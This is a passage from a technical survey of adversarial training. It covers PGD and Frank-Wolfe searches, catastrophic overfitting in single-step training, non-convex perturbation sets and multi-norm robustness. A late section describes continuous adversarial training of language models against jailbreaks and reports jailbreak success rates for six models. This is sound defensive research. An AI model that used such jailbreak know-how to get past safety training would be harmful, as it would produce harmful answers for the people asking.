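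Training would need far more of these computations than testing does. Even at 100 seconds per image, a pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take one machine 58 days, and the weights would change many times during it. Training programs therefore use approximate searches such as PGD.

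## Searching the set for the worst perturbation

Approximate searches use the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation to find a point in S with a higher loss, though not necessarily the highest. Computing this gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

For fixed weights and a single example, h(v) is the loss at perturbation v, and g is the gradient of h at the current v.

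### One step

The shortest search calculates the gradient only once:

1. Calculate g at v = 0.
2. Replace the loss by its linear approximation, h(0) + g·v.
3. Return the v in S that makes g·v largest.

Because S is compact, the third step has a solution. Its formulas are the same as those for linear models, with g in place of the weights. If S is an ℓ∞ ball, this search is the fast gradient sign method.

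The search's worst-case error depends on how much the loss curves. Suppose g changes by at most β_v times the Euclidean distance moved. Then h(v) differs from its linear approximation by at most β_v‖v‖₂²/2, which is at most β_v r²/2 if no perturbation in S is longer than r. The approximation can be too high at the point the search picks and too low at the true worst point, so the search can miss the maximum by up to twice this bound, or β_v r².

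For an ℓ∞ ball, the longest perturbation has Euclidean length r√d, and the bound on the linearization error becomes β_v r²d/2. On CIFAR-10 this is about 1.5β_v at r = 8/255 and 6β_v at r = 16/255. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite β_v covers them, but the same dependence on length appears in experiments. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) by setting some entries of a perturbation to zero, which shortens it without changing its largest entry. The linear approximation became more accurate as the Euclidean length fell.

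### Projected gradient descent

PGD takes several shorter steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, give the usual version for an ℓ∞ ball:

1. Start at v = 0 or at a random point of S.
2. Calculate g at the current v.
3. Move every value by a fixed step size η in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Reset any value above r to r and any value below −r to −r.
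5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a chosen number of times.

An attacker can run the whole procedure from several random starts and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

The fourth step projects a point outside S onto the nearest point of S. Convexity makes that nearest point unique. If two points of S were equally near, the point halfway between them would also be in S and would be nearer still. On a circle without its interior, which is not convex, every point is equally near to the centre, so the centre has no unique projection. Projection onto a convex set also never moves two points further apart, a property used in proofs that PGD converges.

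The step size has to suit the size of the set. Opposite faces of an ℓ∞ ball of radius r are 2r apart, so k steps of size η can reach every point from every start only if kη is at least 2r. With η = r/6, that means at least 12 steps. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained networks with this step size and between 10 and 40 steps, and found little or no benefit from using more than 12.

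The textbook version of PGD moves by η·g instead of using only the signs. For a concave loss and η = 1/β_v, its loss after k steps from v = 0 is within β_v r²/(2k) of the maximum, where r is again a Euclidean radius. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, because PGD can stop at a local maximum and finding the global one is NP-hard in general. PGD is still useful because the local maxima seem to be about equally high. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD around the same image, the end points had similar losses even though they were about as far apart as random points of the ball, which works out to roughly 0.41ρ. The loss dipped along the straight line between two of the end points. These runs could still have missed a much higher isolated peak.

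A k-step search needs k gradients, and the weight update needs one more. An epoch (one pass through the training data) therefore takes about eleven times as much computation with ten-step PGD as in ordinary training, and about twice as much with a single-step search.

### Frank-Wolfe

The Frank-Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, never leaves the set and so needs no projection:

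1. Start at any v in S.
2. Calculate g at the current v.
3. Find the point s in S that makes g·s largest.
4. Replace v by (1 − γ)v + γs, where γ is between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually with smaller and smaller γ.

Because S is convex, the average in the fourth step stays inside S. If the first γ is 1, the result after k steps is a weighted average of at most k extreme points. On an ℓ₁ ball, each extreme point changes one value of the image, so k steps change at most k values.

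PGD and Frank-Wolfe thus ask two different questions about S, and for the three standard balls both have short answers:

| Ball of radius r | Nearest point to a point u outside the ball | Point that maximizes g·v |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | r·u/‖u‖₂ | r·g/‖g‖₂ |
| ℓ∞ | reset each value beyond ±r to ±r | r times the sign of g, in every position |
| ℓ₁ | move every value towards 0 by the same amount τ, stopping at 0, where τ makes the absolute values add up to r | r times the sign of g in the position where g is largest in absolute value, 0 elsewhere |

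Only the ℓ₁ projection takes some work, because it requires finding τ. For u = (3, 2, 0.5) and r = 2, τ is 1.5 and the nearest point is (1.5, 0.5, 0).

Linear maximization is easier than projection on some sets, which is the usual reason for choosing Frank-Wolfe, and it is never much harder. *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection* (2025) shows that on any convex compact set, multiplying g by a very large number λ and projecting the result solves the linear problem to high precision. On an ℓ∞ ball, this sets every value with a nonzero gradient to r or −r, as in the table. A PGD step with a large enough η is therefore the same as a Frank-Wolfe step with γ = 1.

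The diameter enters through the length of a step. Moving a fraction γ of the way from v to s covers a distance of at most γρ. Define the Frank-Wolfe gap at v as

c(v) = max over u in S of g·(u − v),

which is the improvement that the linear approximation predicts for the best move within S. One step then raises the loss by at least γ·c(v) − β_v γ²ρ²/2.

If h is concave, its graph lies below the linear approximation, so c(v) is at least the distance from h(v) to the maximum. Choosing γ = 2/(k + 2) in step k, counted from 0, and applying the inequality repeatedly shows that after k steps the loss is within

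2β_v ρ²/(k + 2)

of the maximum. The smallest gap found so far shrinks at the same rate, with a larger constant.

Without concavity the method may approach a local maximum or some other point where the gap is zero, and the guarantee covers only the gap. Take k steps with γ = 1/√k and add up the k inequalities. The total rise can't exceed h₀, the distance from the starting loss to the maximum, so the average gap is at most

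(h₀ + β_v ρ²/2)/√k.

Lacoste-Julien first proved a rate of this kind in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives* (2016). *Linearly Convergent Frank-Wolfe with Backtracking Line-Search* (2018) gives the constant in that result as max{2h₀, β_v ρ²}, which is never smaller than the numerator above. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) gives it as max{h₀, β_v ρ²}. According to *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023), no analysis can improve on the 1/√k rate.

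When the term β_v ρ² dominates, doubling the size of S multiplies the number of steps needed for a given accuracy by 4 if the loss is concave and by 16 if it isn't. When h₀ dominates, the growth depends on how fast h₀ rises with S. PGD can be less sensitive to the size of S. *Frank-Wolfe with a Nearest Extreme Point Oracle* (2021) points out that for losses with enough curvature, the error of projected gradient methods shrinks by a constant factor per step regardless of the diameter, while the fast variants of Frank-Wolfe on flat-sided sets slow down as ρ² grows.

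### Judging the answer

The length of the gradient is a poor test of whether a search has finished. At a maximum on the edge of S the loss may still be rising steeply in a direction that leads out of the set. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the quality of a perturbation by the gap c(v), under the name first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an ℓ∞ ball it has the closed form

c(v) = r‖g‖₁ − v·g.

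Suppose an image has two values, r = 1, and the loss is h(v) = 2v₁ + v₂ − v₂². The gradient is (2, 1 − 2v₂), and the searches give:

| Point v | How the search reaches it | Loss | Gradient | c(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | start | 0 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| (1, 1) | one signed step of size 1 | 2 | (2, −1) | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | PGD, first step of size 0.5 | 1.25 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0.5) | PGD, second step of size 0.5 | 2.25 | (2, 0) | 0 |

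At (1, 1), for example, ‖g‖₁ = 3 and v·g = 2 − 1 = 1, so the gap is 2. The single step overshoots in the second value, and its loss is 0.25 below the maximum. PGD finds the maximum exactly, where the gap is zero but the gradient is not. Frank-Wolfe with γ = 1, 2/3 and 1/2 zigzags, with losses of 2, 1.56 and 2.22.

The gap is zero when, for every value, either the gradient is zero or the perturbation is already at its limit in the direction that raises the loss. This proves that v is a worst perturbation for a concave loss, but not for a neural network. For example, the tent built from three ReLUs is flat at zero between −2 and −1, so the gap is zero there even though the maximum loss over [−2, 2] is 1. A network with tiny gradients everywhere would also have small gaps everywhere, because the gap c(v) is never more than ρ‖g‖₂.

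Wang and colleagues tested the measure on an eight-layer network for CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255. They sorted PGD perturbations of the test images into 20 groups by their gap, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with smaller gaps had higher loss and lower accuracy. They then trained networks using 20 PGD steps, varying the step size between networks. Step sizes of r/2 and r/4 gave the most robust networks and the gaps most concentrated near zero, although the distribution of the training loss hardly differed between step sizes.

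Finding the worst perturbation precisely mattered less at the start of training. Replacing PGD with single steps for the first 20 of 120 epochs made the final network more robust and raised the share of perturbations with a gap below 0.1 late in training from under 30% to over 35%. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a schedule that lets PGD stop at a large gap early on and lowers the allowed gap to zero towards the end.

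### When single-step training collapses

A rough search for the worst perturbation may be enough early in training. Using a single step throughout would save a lot of computation, but it can work for a while and then fail completely. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Within about an epoch, the network loses nearly all its accuracy against multi-step attacks, while still resisting the single-step attack used in training.

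"Fast is better than free" reports results for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained at r = 8/255 and attacked with 50 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts. Training with a single step from v = 0 produced a network with 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack. Starting from a random point of S raised accuracy under attack to 44.01%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 reduced it to 0.00%. Training with seven-step PGD reached 50.69% under attack but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for single-step training.

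Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the comparison for every radius from 1/255 to 16/255, with five runs per setting and the same strong attack. All methods did about equally well up to 6/255. Beyond that, training from v = 0 collapsed. A random start kept single-step training working up to 9/255, and at 10/255 it collapsed too. Average accuracy under attack at two of the radii was:

| Search during training | r = 8/255 | r = 16/255 |
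|---|---|---|
| One step from v = 0 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| One step from a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| One step with the GradAlign penalty | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The 9.92% is an average over runs that varied widely (a standard deviation of 14 points), so two steps prevented the collapse in only some runs. The safe radius also depends on the data. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a random start already failed at 8/255. Longer training is also a risk. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10, from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

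Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by adding variety, because a step from v = 0 always ends at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing ten-step PGD to end at corners too. The network reached 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so corners do no harm if the search picks them well. They argued that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. A random start followed by a step of 10/255 and clipping gives a typical Euclidean length of about 7/255·√d instead of 8/255·√d, which cuts the bound on the linearization error by about a fifth. A plain step of 7/255 with no randomness should then work about equally well, and it did, with 45.35% against 45.60% for the random start when they stopped both runs early.

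Step length can't fully explain the failure. On ImageNet photographs with r = 6/255, the random start collapsed to 0.1% while plain single steps kept 20.6%, though each method was run only once. A shorter step delays the failure, but that doesn't explain why a network that was nearly linear across S suddenly stops being so.

In one single-step training run at 8/255, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy against the single step jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point of S around it. This cosine is 1 if the loss is linear there, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. GradAlign, the penalty in the table, keeps the cosine high and prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 runs, but it makes single-step training about three times slower. In a tiny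 network with four filters, one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise, and deleting it raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to one filter in deep networks.

### A geometric signal

Frank-Wolfe can show the same bending with less computation. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, divide the Euclidean length of an ℓ∞ perturbation by r√d, the largest length possible, and call this ratio the distortion.

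Each Frank-Wolfe step on an ℓ∞ ball aims at a corner, and the final perturbation is a weighted average of those corners. If the gradient keeps its signs along the way, the corners coincide and the distortion is 1. Suppose instead that the search averages two corners equally and that they disagree in m of the d values. Those m values cancel to zero and the others stay at ±r, so the distortion is √(1 − m/d). The general formula is

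√(1 − 2·Σ aᵢaⱼ(1 − cos θᵢⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of steps, aᵢ is the weight of the i-th corner in the average and θᵢⱼ is the angle between two corners. High distortion therefore means that the gradient's signs hardly changed, and Tsiligkaridis and Roberts prove that all the intermediate perturbations are then close to the final one. The later steps have added little, and one step would have been nearly as good.

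A network trained on CIFAR-10 with single-step perturbations at r = 8/255 reached peak robustness at epoch 15 and lost it around epoch 23. The distortion of ten-step Frank-Wolfe perturbations fell at the same time. The fall was also visible with two steps, even though the two-step attack fooled the network only 16% of the time. More than 30% of the gradient signs changed between the two steps in collapsed networks, compared with as little as 10% in robust ones. If the two steps are averaged equally, this corresponds to a distortion below 0.84 in collapsed networks and up to 0.95 in robust ones. The distortion of PGD perturbations doesn't reveal the collapse, because a large step size pushes them into the corners of the set in either case.

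The adaptive training method measures the two-step distortion on the first few batches of each epoch. It adds two steps to the search if the distortion is below a threshold and halves the number of steps if it is above. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, it trained in 16.9 minutes and reached 45.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Ten-step PGD took 49.8 minutes to reach 45.38%, and two-step PGD took 15.3 minutes to reach 44.12%, so the adaptive method's advantage over two-step training is small at this radius. The advantage was clearer at 16/255, where the adaptive method kept 29.57% accuracy against 50-step PGD and two-step training kept 24.76%.

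### Drifting weights

A single-step search returns a point of S, so the loss it finds can't exceed the true maximum. Single-step training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the robust loss G(w). This reduces G only as long as the bound stays close to it, and the procedure doesn't include a check for that.

The most detailed record of what happens when the bound becomes loose is *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, November 2026). Pan retrained a CIFAR-10 network with plain single steps at 8/255 and saved it every 100 batches, along with a running average of its weights. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy against PGD throughout. Pan then measured the single-step training loss and robustness along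 straight lines from the averaged weights to the current ones. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, but on the paths that ended after the collapse, robustness dropped by 69% to 77%. When a loss is nearly flat in some direction, gradient descent has almost no tendency to bring the weights back after they move that way.

What moves them is less clear. Pan attributes the drift to gradient noise with no steady push, but also reports that this doesn't hold for plain single-step training, where the average eventually follows the weights. Pan measured the flat path in this same kind of run.

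Two other papers from 2026 examine what the network learns. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the single step used to attack a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 and much lower for one of 2/255, so the network had learned to resist certain step lengths and not the whole ball. They recommend varying the length during training. This is consistent with the corner experiment, whose ten-step search doesn't need variety to find high losses. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. The comparison is supported by the fact that collapsed networks sometimes classify single-step adversarial images better than clean ones, as if the perturbation revealed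 the label.

Early warning is therefore possible, but only at a fine time scale. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradients before and after the single step, which training already computes. In one run, their measure began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy against PGD visibly separated from accuracy against the single step. A weak multi-step attack can't replace this measure, because in Pan's runs accuracy against three small PGD steps rose to 86% while ten steps broke the network.

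Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy against ten-step PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. The reset can't rescue plain single-step training, because the running average drifts too, so Pan combines it with penalties that keep the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images similar. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset. None of the four runs with it collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. The timing of the reset matters a great deal. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by an epoch and lowered the final accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%. Four runs without a collapse are also weak evidence, since by Pan's own calculation they are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

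Single-step methods nevertheless nearly match PGD at the usual radius. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained models with over twenty methods under identical conditions at 8/255, with three runs each. On CIFAR-10, the best multi-step method, PGD with averaged weights, reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack in 7,027 seconds. LIET, a single-step method, reached 49.99% in 2,605 seconds, and on TinyImageNet it matched PGD in less than half the time. Some other single-step methods are still unreliable. ELLE, which penalizes departures from linearity, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points.

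## Perturbation sets that are not convex

When S is not convex, a point that PGD projects back onto S can have several nearest points in it, and the averages of points of S that Frank-Wolfe takes can land outside it. Many realistic changes form sets that are not convex, including repainting a few pixels, shifting a picture or swapping a word. The sets described below are all compact, so a continuous loss still has a worst perturbation, but finding it is difficult.

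### A few pixels

Suppose the adversary may change at most k values of an image, each by at most c. If k = 1, it may change the first value or the second, but the average of those two changes alters both values and exceeds the limit, so S is not convex. For an image with two values, this S is shaped like a plus sign. In general, S is a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of k values.

The set S contains the perturbations with at most k nonzero entries, each between −c and c. The average of two points in S can have more than k nonzero entries and so lie outside S. Projection onto S keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, clips them to ±c and sets the rest to zero. This is quick, but when entries tie in absolute value, there can be more than one nearest point. With k = 1 and c = 1, the point (1, 1) is equally near to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two almost identical points on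 either side of the tie can have projections √2 apart. PGD still runs, but convergence proofs that require projection never to move points further apart no longer apply.

A linear function is still easy to maximize over S, because the adversary can rank the values by how much changing each one would raise the function, then change the top k. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, built this calculation into a verifier for attacks on a few pixels. They also worked out the convex hull of S. If every value can move equally far up and down, the hull is the part of an ℓ₁ ball of radius kc that lies inside the cube of side 2c. Otherwise, the ℓ₁ ball is stretched by different amounts in different directions.

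Both constraints that define the hull, the ℓ₁ ball and the cube, are needed. Suppose k = 2 and the possible gains from four values are 5, 3, 2 and 1. The maximum over both S and the hull is 5 + 3 = 8. With the ℓ₁ ball alone, the adversary could use its whole budget on the best value and gain 10, and with the cube alone it could change all four values and gain 11. In high dimensions the ℓ₁ ball has almost the same volume as the hull, but its sharp corners still loosen the bound. The exact calculation made the verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

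### The convex hull as a repair

Replacing S with its convex hull makes averaging and projection work again. The hull of a compact set in finite dimensions is also compact, and its diameter is the same as that of S. To prove this, take two points of the hull, u = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ and v = Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ, where all uᵢ and vⱼ are in S and each list of nonnegative weights adds up to 1. Then

‖u − v‖ = ‖Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢ − vⱼ)‖ ≤ Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ‖uᵢ − vⱼ‖ ≤ ρ,

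and the hull's diameter can't be less than ρ because the hull contains S. The proof works in any norm.

Pokutta and Xu (2017), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, use the hull for a planning problem in which at most k rewards may differ from their expected values, each by at most c. They bound the hull's diameter by twice the diameter of S, and the proof above removes the factor of 2. They seem to use "diameter" to mean the radius, since they also say that a ball of radius c has diameter at most c. Their final bound, 2c√k, is still the exact diameter, because S contains a perturbation of length c√k and its negative. One part of their error bound is proportional to the diameter divided by the square root of the number of rounds, so doubling the diameter by mistake would quadruple the number of rounds that this part seems to require.

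Other convex sets that contain S can be much wider. The smallest box around the few-pixel set is the whole cube, with diameter 2c√d. For a CIFAR-10 image and k = 10, that is 17.5 times the diameter of S.

By the extreme-point argument, the hull gives the same robust loss as S when the loss is linear or convex in v. For other losses it gives only an upper bound, because the hull contains perturbations the adversary can't make. For example, let k = 1 and c = 1, and let the loss be the smaller of v₁ and v₂, which a network can calculate with one ReLU as v₁ − ReLU(v₁ − v₂). This loss is positive only if both values rise, so changing one value can't raise it above 0. But the hull contains (½, ½), where the loss is ½. A low robust loss over the hull still guarantees a low one over S, but in such cases a network trained against the hull may lose accuracy by learning to resist perturbations that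 can't happen.

### Several norms at once

A network that resists one kind of perturbation may be weak against another. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network against an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03. The network classified 50.7% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks but only 16.0% under ℓ₁ attacks of radius 12. Training a network to resist both requires S to be a union of balls.

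A union of ℓₚ balls around the same input is not convex unless one ball contains the others. For example, a perturbation that changes 12 colour values by 1 each is in the ℓ₁ ball of radius 12, and one that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 is in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Their average changes 12 values by more than 0.5, so it is outside the ℓ∞ ball, and its absolute changes add up to about 54, so it is outside the ℓ₁ ball. Its Euclidean length is about 2, so it is also outside an ℓ₂ ball of radius 0.5.

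The hull is unnecessary here, because the largest loss over a union is the largest of the separate maxima and each ball is convex. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proposed two methods based on separate searches. MAX runs PGD in each ball and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss, while AVG trains on all of them. Maini and colleagues replaced the separate searches with a single one, multi steepest descent (MSD):

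1. Start at v = 0.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current v.
3. For each norm, take the step that suits that norm and project the result onto that norm's ball.
4. Keep whichever of these points has the highest loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a chosen number of times.

Every point the search keeps is in one of the balls, so it never leaves their union, and it can switch between balls along the way. Maini and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 images with many kinds of attack, and counted an image as correct only if every attack failed. The radii for ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ were 0.3, 2 and 10 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10.

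| Training | MNIST, all attacks | CIFAR-10, all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 3.7% | 15.6% |
| ℓ₂ only | 0.4% | 27.5% |
| ℓ₁ only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MAX | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| AVG | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 58.4% | 47.0% |

If every search found the true maximum, MAX would solve the inner problem exactly and MSD could not improve on it. MSD's lead must therefore come from imperfect searches. On MNIST, nearly all the networks kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient-based attacks, and most of the damage came from an attack that doesn't use gradients. MAX was also hard to tune, and only a tenth of the settings gave more than 40% accuracy.

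MSD's lead nearly disappeared in a later comparison. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, took a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and trained it for three more epochs with each method. Accuracy over the union was 42.6% with MSD, 42.2% with MAX and 40.6% with AVG. Their method, E-AT, also reached 42.2%, and took 160 seconds per epoch, compared with 306 for MSD and 466 for MAX.

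E-AT is fast because it alternates between ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ and leaves out ℓ₂. It omits ℓ₂ because a linear classifier that is robust on the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ balls is also robust on their convex hull, as Croce and Hein pointed out in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019). The classifier's boundary is flat, so if both balls are on the correct side, their hull is too. With radii of 12 for ℓ₁ and 8/255 for ℓ∞, the largest ℓ₂ ball inside the union has a radius of about 0.22, but the largest one inside the hull has a radius of 0.61. This exceeds the usual ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, so the linear classifier is also robust to ℓ₂ perturbations of that size.

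This is only a conjecture for neural networks, though E-AT's 68.1% accuracy against ℓ₂ attacks, compared with 67.0% for MAX, supports it. *S2O* (2026) provides a more recent test at other radii. It adds a penalty that reduces correlations between weights to the multi-norm method of *RAMP* (2024), and compares the result on CIFAR-10 with older methods, one of which appears to be E-AT.

| Method | Union accuracy at ℓ∞ 2/255, ℓ₂ 0.5, ℓ₁ 12 | Union accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ₂ 1.5, ℓ₁ 12 |
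|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 55.4% | 25.5% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 56.4% | 35.6% |
| RAMP | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| RAMP with S2O | 59.9% | 37.5% |

An ℓ₂ radius of 1.5 is far beyond the hull's 0.61, and E-AT is much less robust than the other methods there, as the geometry would suggest. With an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the hull's ℓ₂ ball shrinks to 0.31, less than the ℓ₂ attack radius of 0.5, yet E-AT still resists ℓ₂ attacks about as well as the others. The hull is therefore a rough guide for networks. For every method and both sets of radii, the union accuracy is within 0.1 percentage points of the accuracy against the most damaging norm, so nearly every image that withstands attacks in that norm also withstands attacks in the others.

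Recent results also cover data sets with 100 classes, instead of the ten in CIFAR-10. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several expert networks and chooses between them for each input, reached a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.21% and 35.84% for MSD. Testing with a single norm still overstates robustness. For ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, *Auto-ART* (2026) found that accuracy against the worst of several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than accuracy against ℓ∞ alone.

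### Rotations and shifts

The set of rotated and shifted copies of an image is not convex, because averaging an image with a shifted copy produces a double exposure, not another shifted copy. Projecting onto this set is also impractical, since finding the rotated copy nearest to an arbitrary image requires a search.

The usual remedy is to describe the change by a rotation angle and two shift distances instead of by pixel values. Limits on these three numbers form a box, which is convex and compact, and clipping moves any point outside the box back into it. With only three numbers to choose, a program can also try a grid of values. This helps because the loss can rise and fall several times as the angle changes.

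A norm ball is a poor substitute for this set because it may have to be very large to include a small shift. Moving a fine black-and-white checkerboard by one pixel reverses the color of almost every pixel. For an image the size of an MNIST digit, the Euclidean length of that change is nearly 28, which is the diameter of the cube of valid images. The convex hull is tighter because it has the same diameter as S, but it includes all the double exposures produced by averaging images in S.

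MAX needs only a separate search for each set, so it can combine rotations with norm balls, and Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network this way. But robustness to one may conflict with robustness to the other. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks and cites norm-bounded changes and rotations as a classic example of perturbations that a network struggles to resist together. In its experiments, three epochs of training on one attack changed robustness to the others, and training on one pixel attack even reduced robustness to that same attack.

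### Word substitutions

If each word in a sentence has a short list of permitted replacements, S is finite and therefore compact, but it isn't convex unless it has only one member. A language model represents each word or part of a word (a token) by a list of numbers called its embedding. The average of two embeddings is usually not the embedding of any word, so averaging two permitted replacements usually doesn't give another one. Projection means finding the nearest permitted word, but there can be more than one, and a small change in the point being projected can switch the result from one word to another.

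Trying every combination of replacements soon becomes impossible, since a 20-word sentence with five options per word has about 10¹⁴ of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen suggest enclosing each word and its replacements in the smallest box that contains their embeddings, which lets a verifier treat words like pixels. The convex hull of the embeddings is smaller than the box and has the same diameter as the original set, whereas the box can be much wider. For example, if d embeddings each have a 1 in a different position and 0 elsewhere, they are √2 apart, but the diagonal of their box is √d.

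### Training on embeddings

Language models must also resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. Searching for such prompts token by token makes adversarial training slow. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings instead, so it can use PGD. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) let each token's embedding move within an ℓ₂ ball of radius 0.05. For a prompt of L tokens, S is a product of L such balls, so it is convex and compact, with a Euclidean diameter of 0.1√L.

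For each harmful request, the inner search looks for the perturbation that makes a harmful answer most likely. Training then makes a safe answer more likely relative to the harmful one, and includes ordinary questions to keep the model useful. The search ignores the probability of the safe answer, so even a perfect search might not find the perturbation with the highest training loss.

Real text occupies only isolated points in this space. A model with 32,000 tokens has at most 32,000 embeddings, and the vectors between them correspond to no text. If a token's nearest neighbour is more than 0.05 away, its ball contains no other real token. Jailbreaks may also add tokens, which changes the prompt's length and takes it outside S. The balls therefore need not contain the real attacks, and a low robust loss over them does not guarantee robustness to attacks made of real text. The convex hull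 of all token embeddings would cover every substitution, but it would also contain a vast number of blends that correspond to no text.

Fu and Wang try to explain why the method works anyway, using a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that solves linear regression problems from N examples in its prompt. If an attacker changes M of the examples by at most q each, their bound on the error is of the order of

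(1 + Mq²/N²) · Σᵢσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + r⁴),

plus a constant. Here r is the radius of the embedding balls during training, and the σᵢ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A larger r makes the bound smaller if the σᵢ stay the same, but training with a different r may change them. The attacker in this model also makes continuous changes, so the theorem doesn't explain the jump from balls to isolated tokens.

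The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Fu and Wang trained six models and tested each with 100 harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. They also tried ER-CAT, a variant that penalizes differences between the σᵢ. The table gives the success rate averaged over the six jailbreaks. The figure in brackets measures usefulness as the share of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to those of an older model.

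| Model | Before | Continuous training | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% (76.9%) | 7.6% (36.7%) | 10.9% (65.1%) |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% (91.0%) | 4.9% (15.8%) | 5.8% (29.1%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% (86.7%) | 12.4% (67.5%) | 5.7% (65.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% (86.0%) | 2.1% (45.7%) | 2.5% (29.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% (91.1%) | 12.5% (77.1%) | 9.0% (74.1%) |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% (64.0%) | 6.1% (41.8%) | 6.3% (40.4%) |

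Continuous adversarial training took less than 17 minutes per model and made jailbreaks, including those that rewrite the whole prompt, much less successful. The protection extends to text that is probably outside the perturbation balls. However, every model became less useful, and Mistral-7B lost most of its usefulness.

The evidence for ER-CAT is weaker. It did worse on both measures for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2B. The safety part of its loss also had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which could by itself explain why Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B stayed more useful. Changing the strength of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 made little consistent difference. Another approach is to add real attacks to the training data. Fu and Wang credit Dékány and colleagues (2025) with training on both jailbreak prompts and perturbed embeddings, which puts some of the isolated points back into the set.

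## The gradient of the worst-case loss

Once a search has returned a perturbation, training has to change the weights to reduce the robust loss G, and gradient descent requires the gradient of G. But G contains a maximum, so a change in the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, and differentiating through the whole search would take a lot of computation. Training programs instead hold the perturbation fixed and take an ordinary gradient step, as if the perturbed image were a normal training image. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this is correct.

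### Danskin's theorem

Let ∇_w H(w, v) be the gradient of the loss H(w, v) with respect to the weights while v stays fixed. The theorem has three hypotheses:

- S is compact and not empty.
- H is continuous, and differentiable in w for every v in S.
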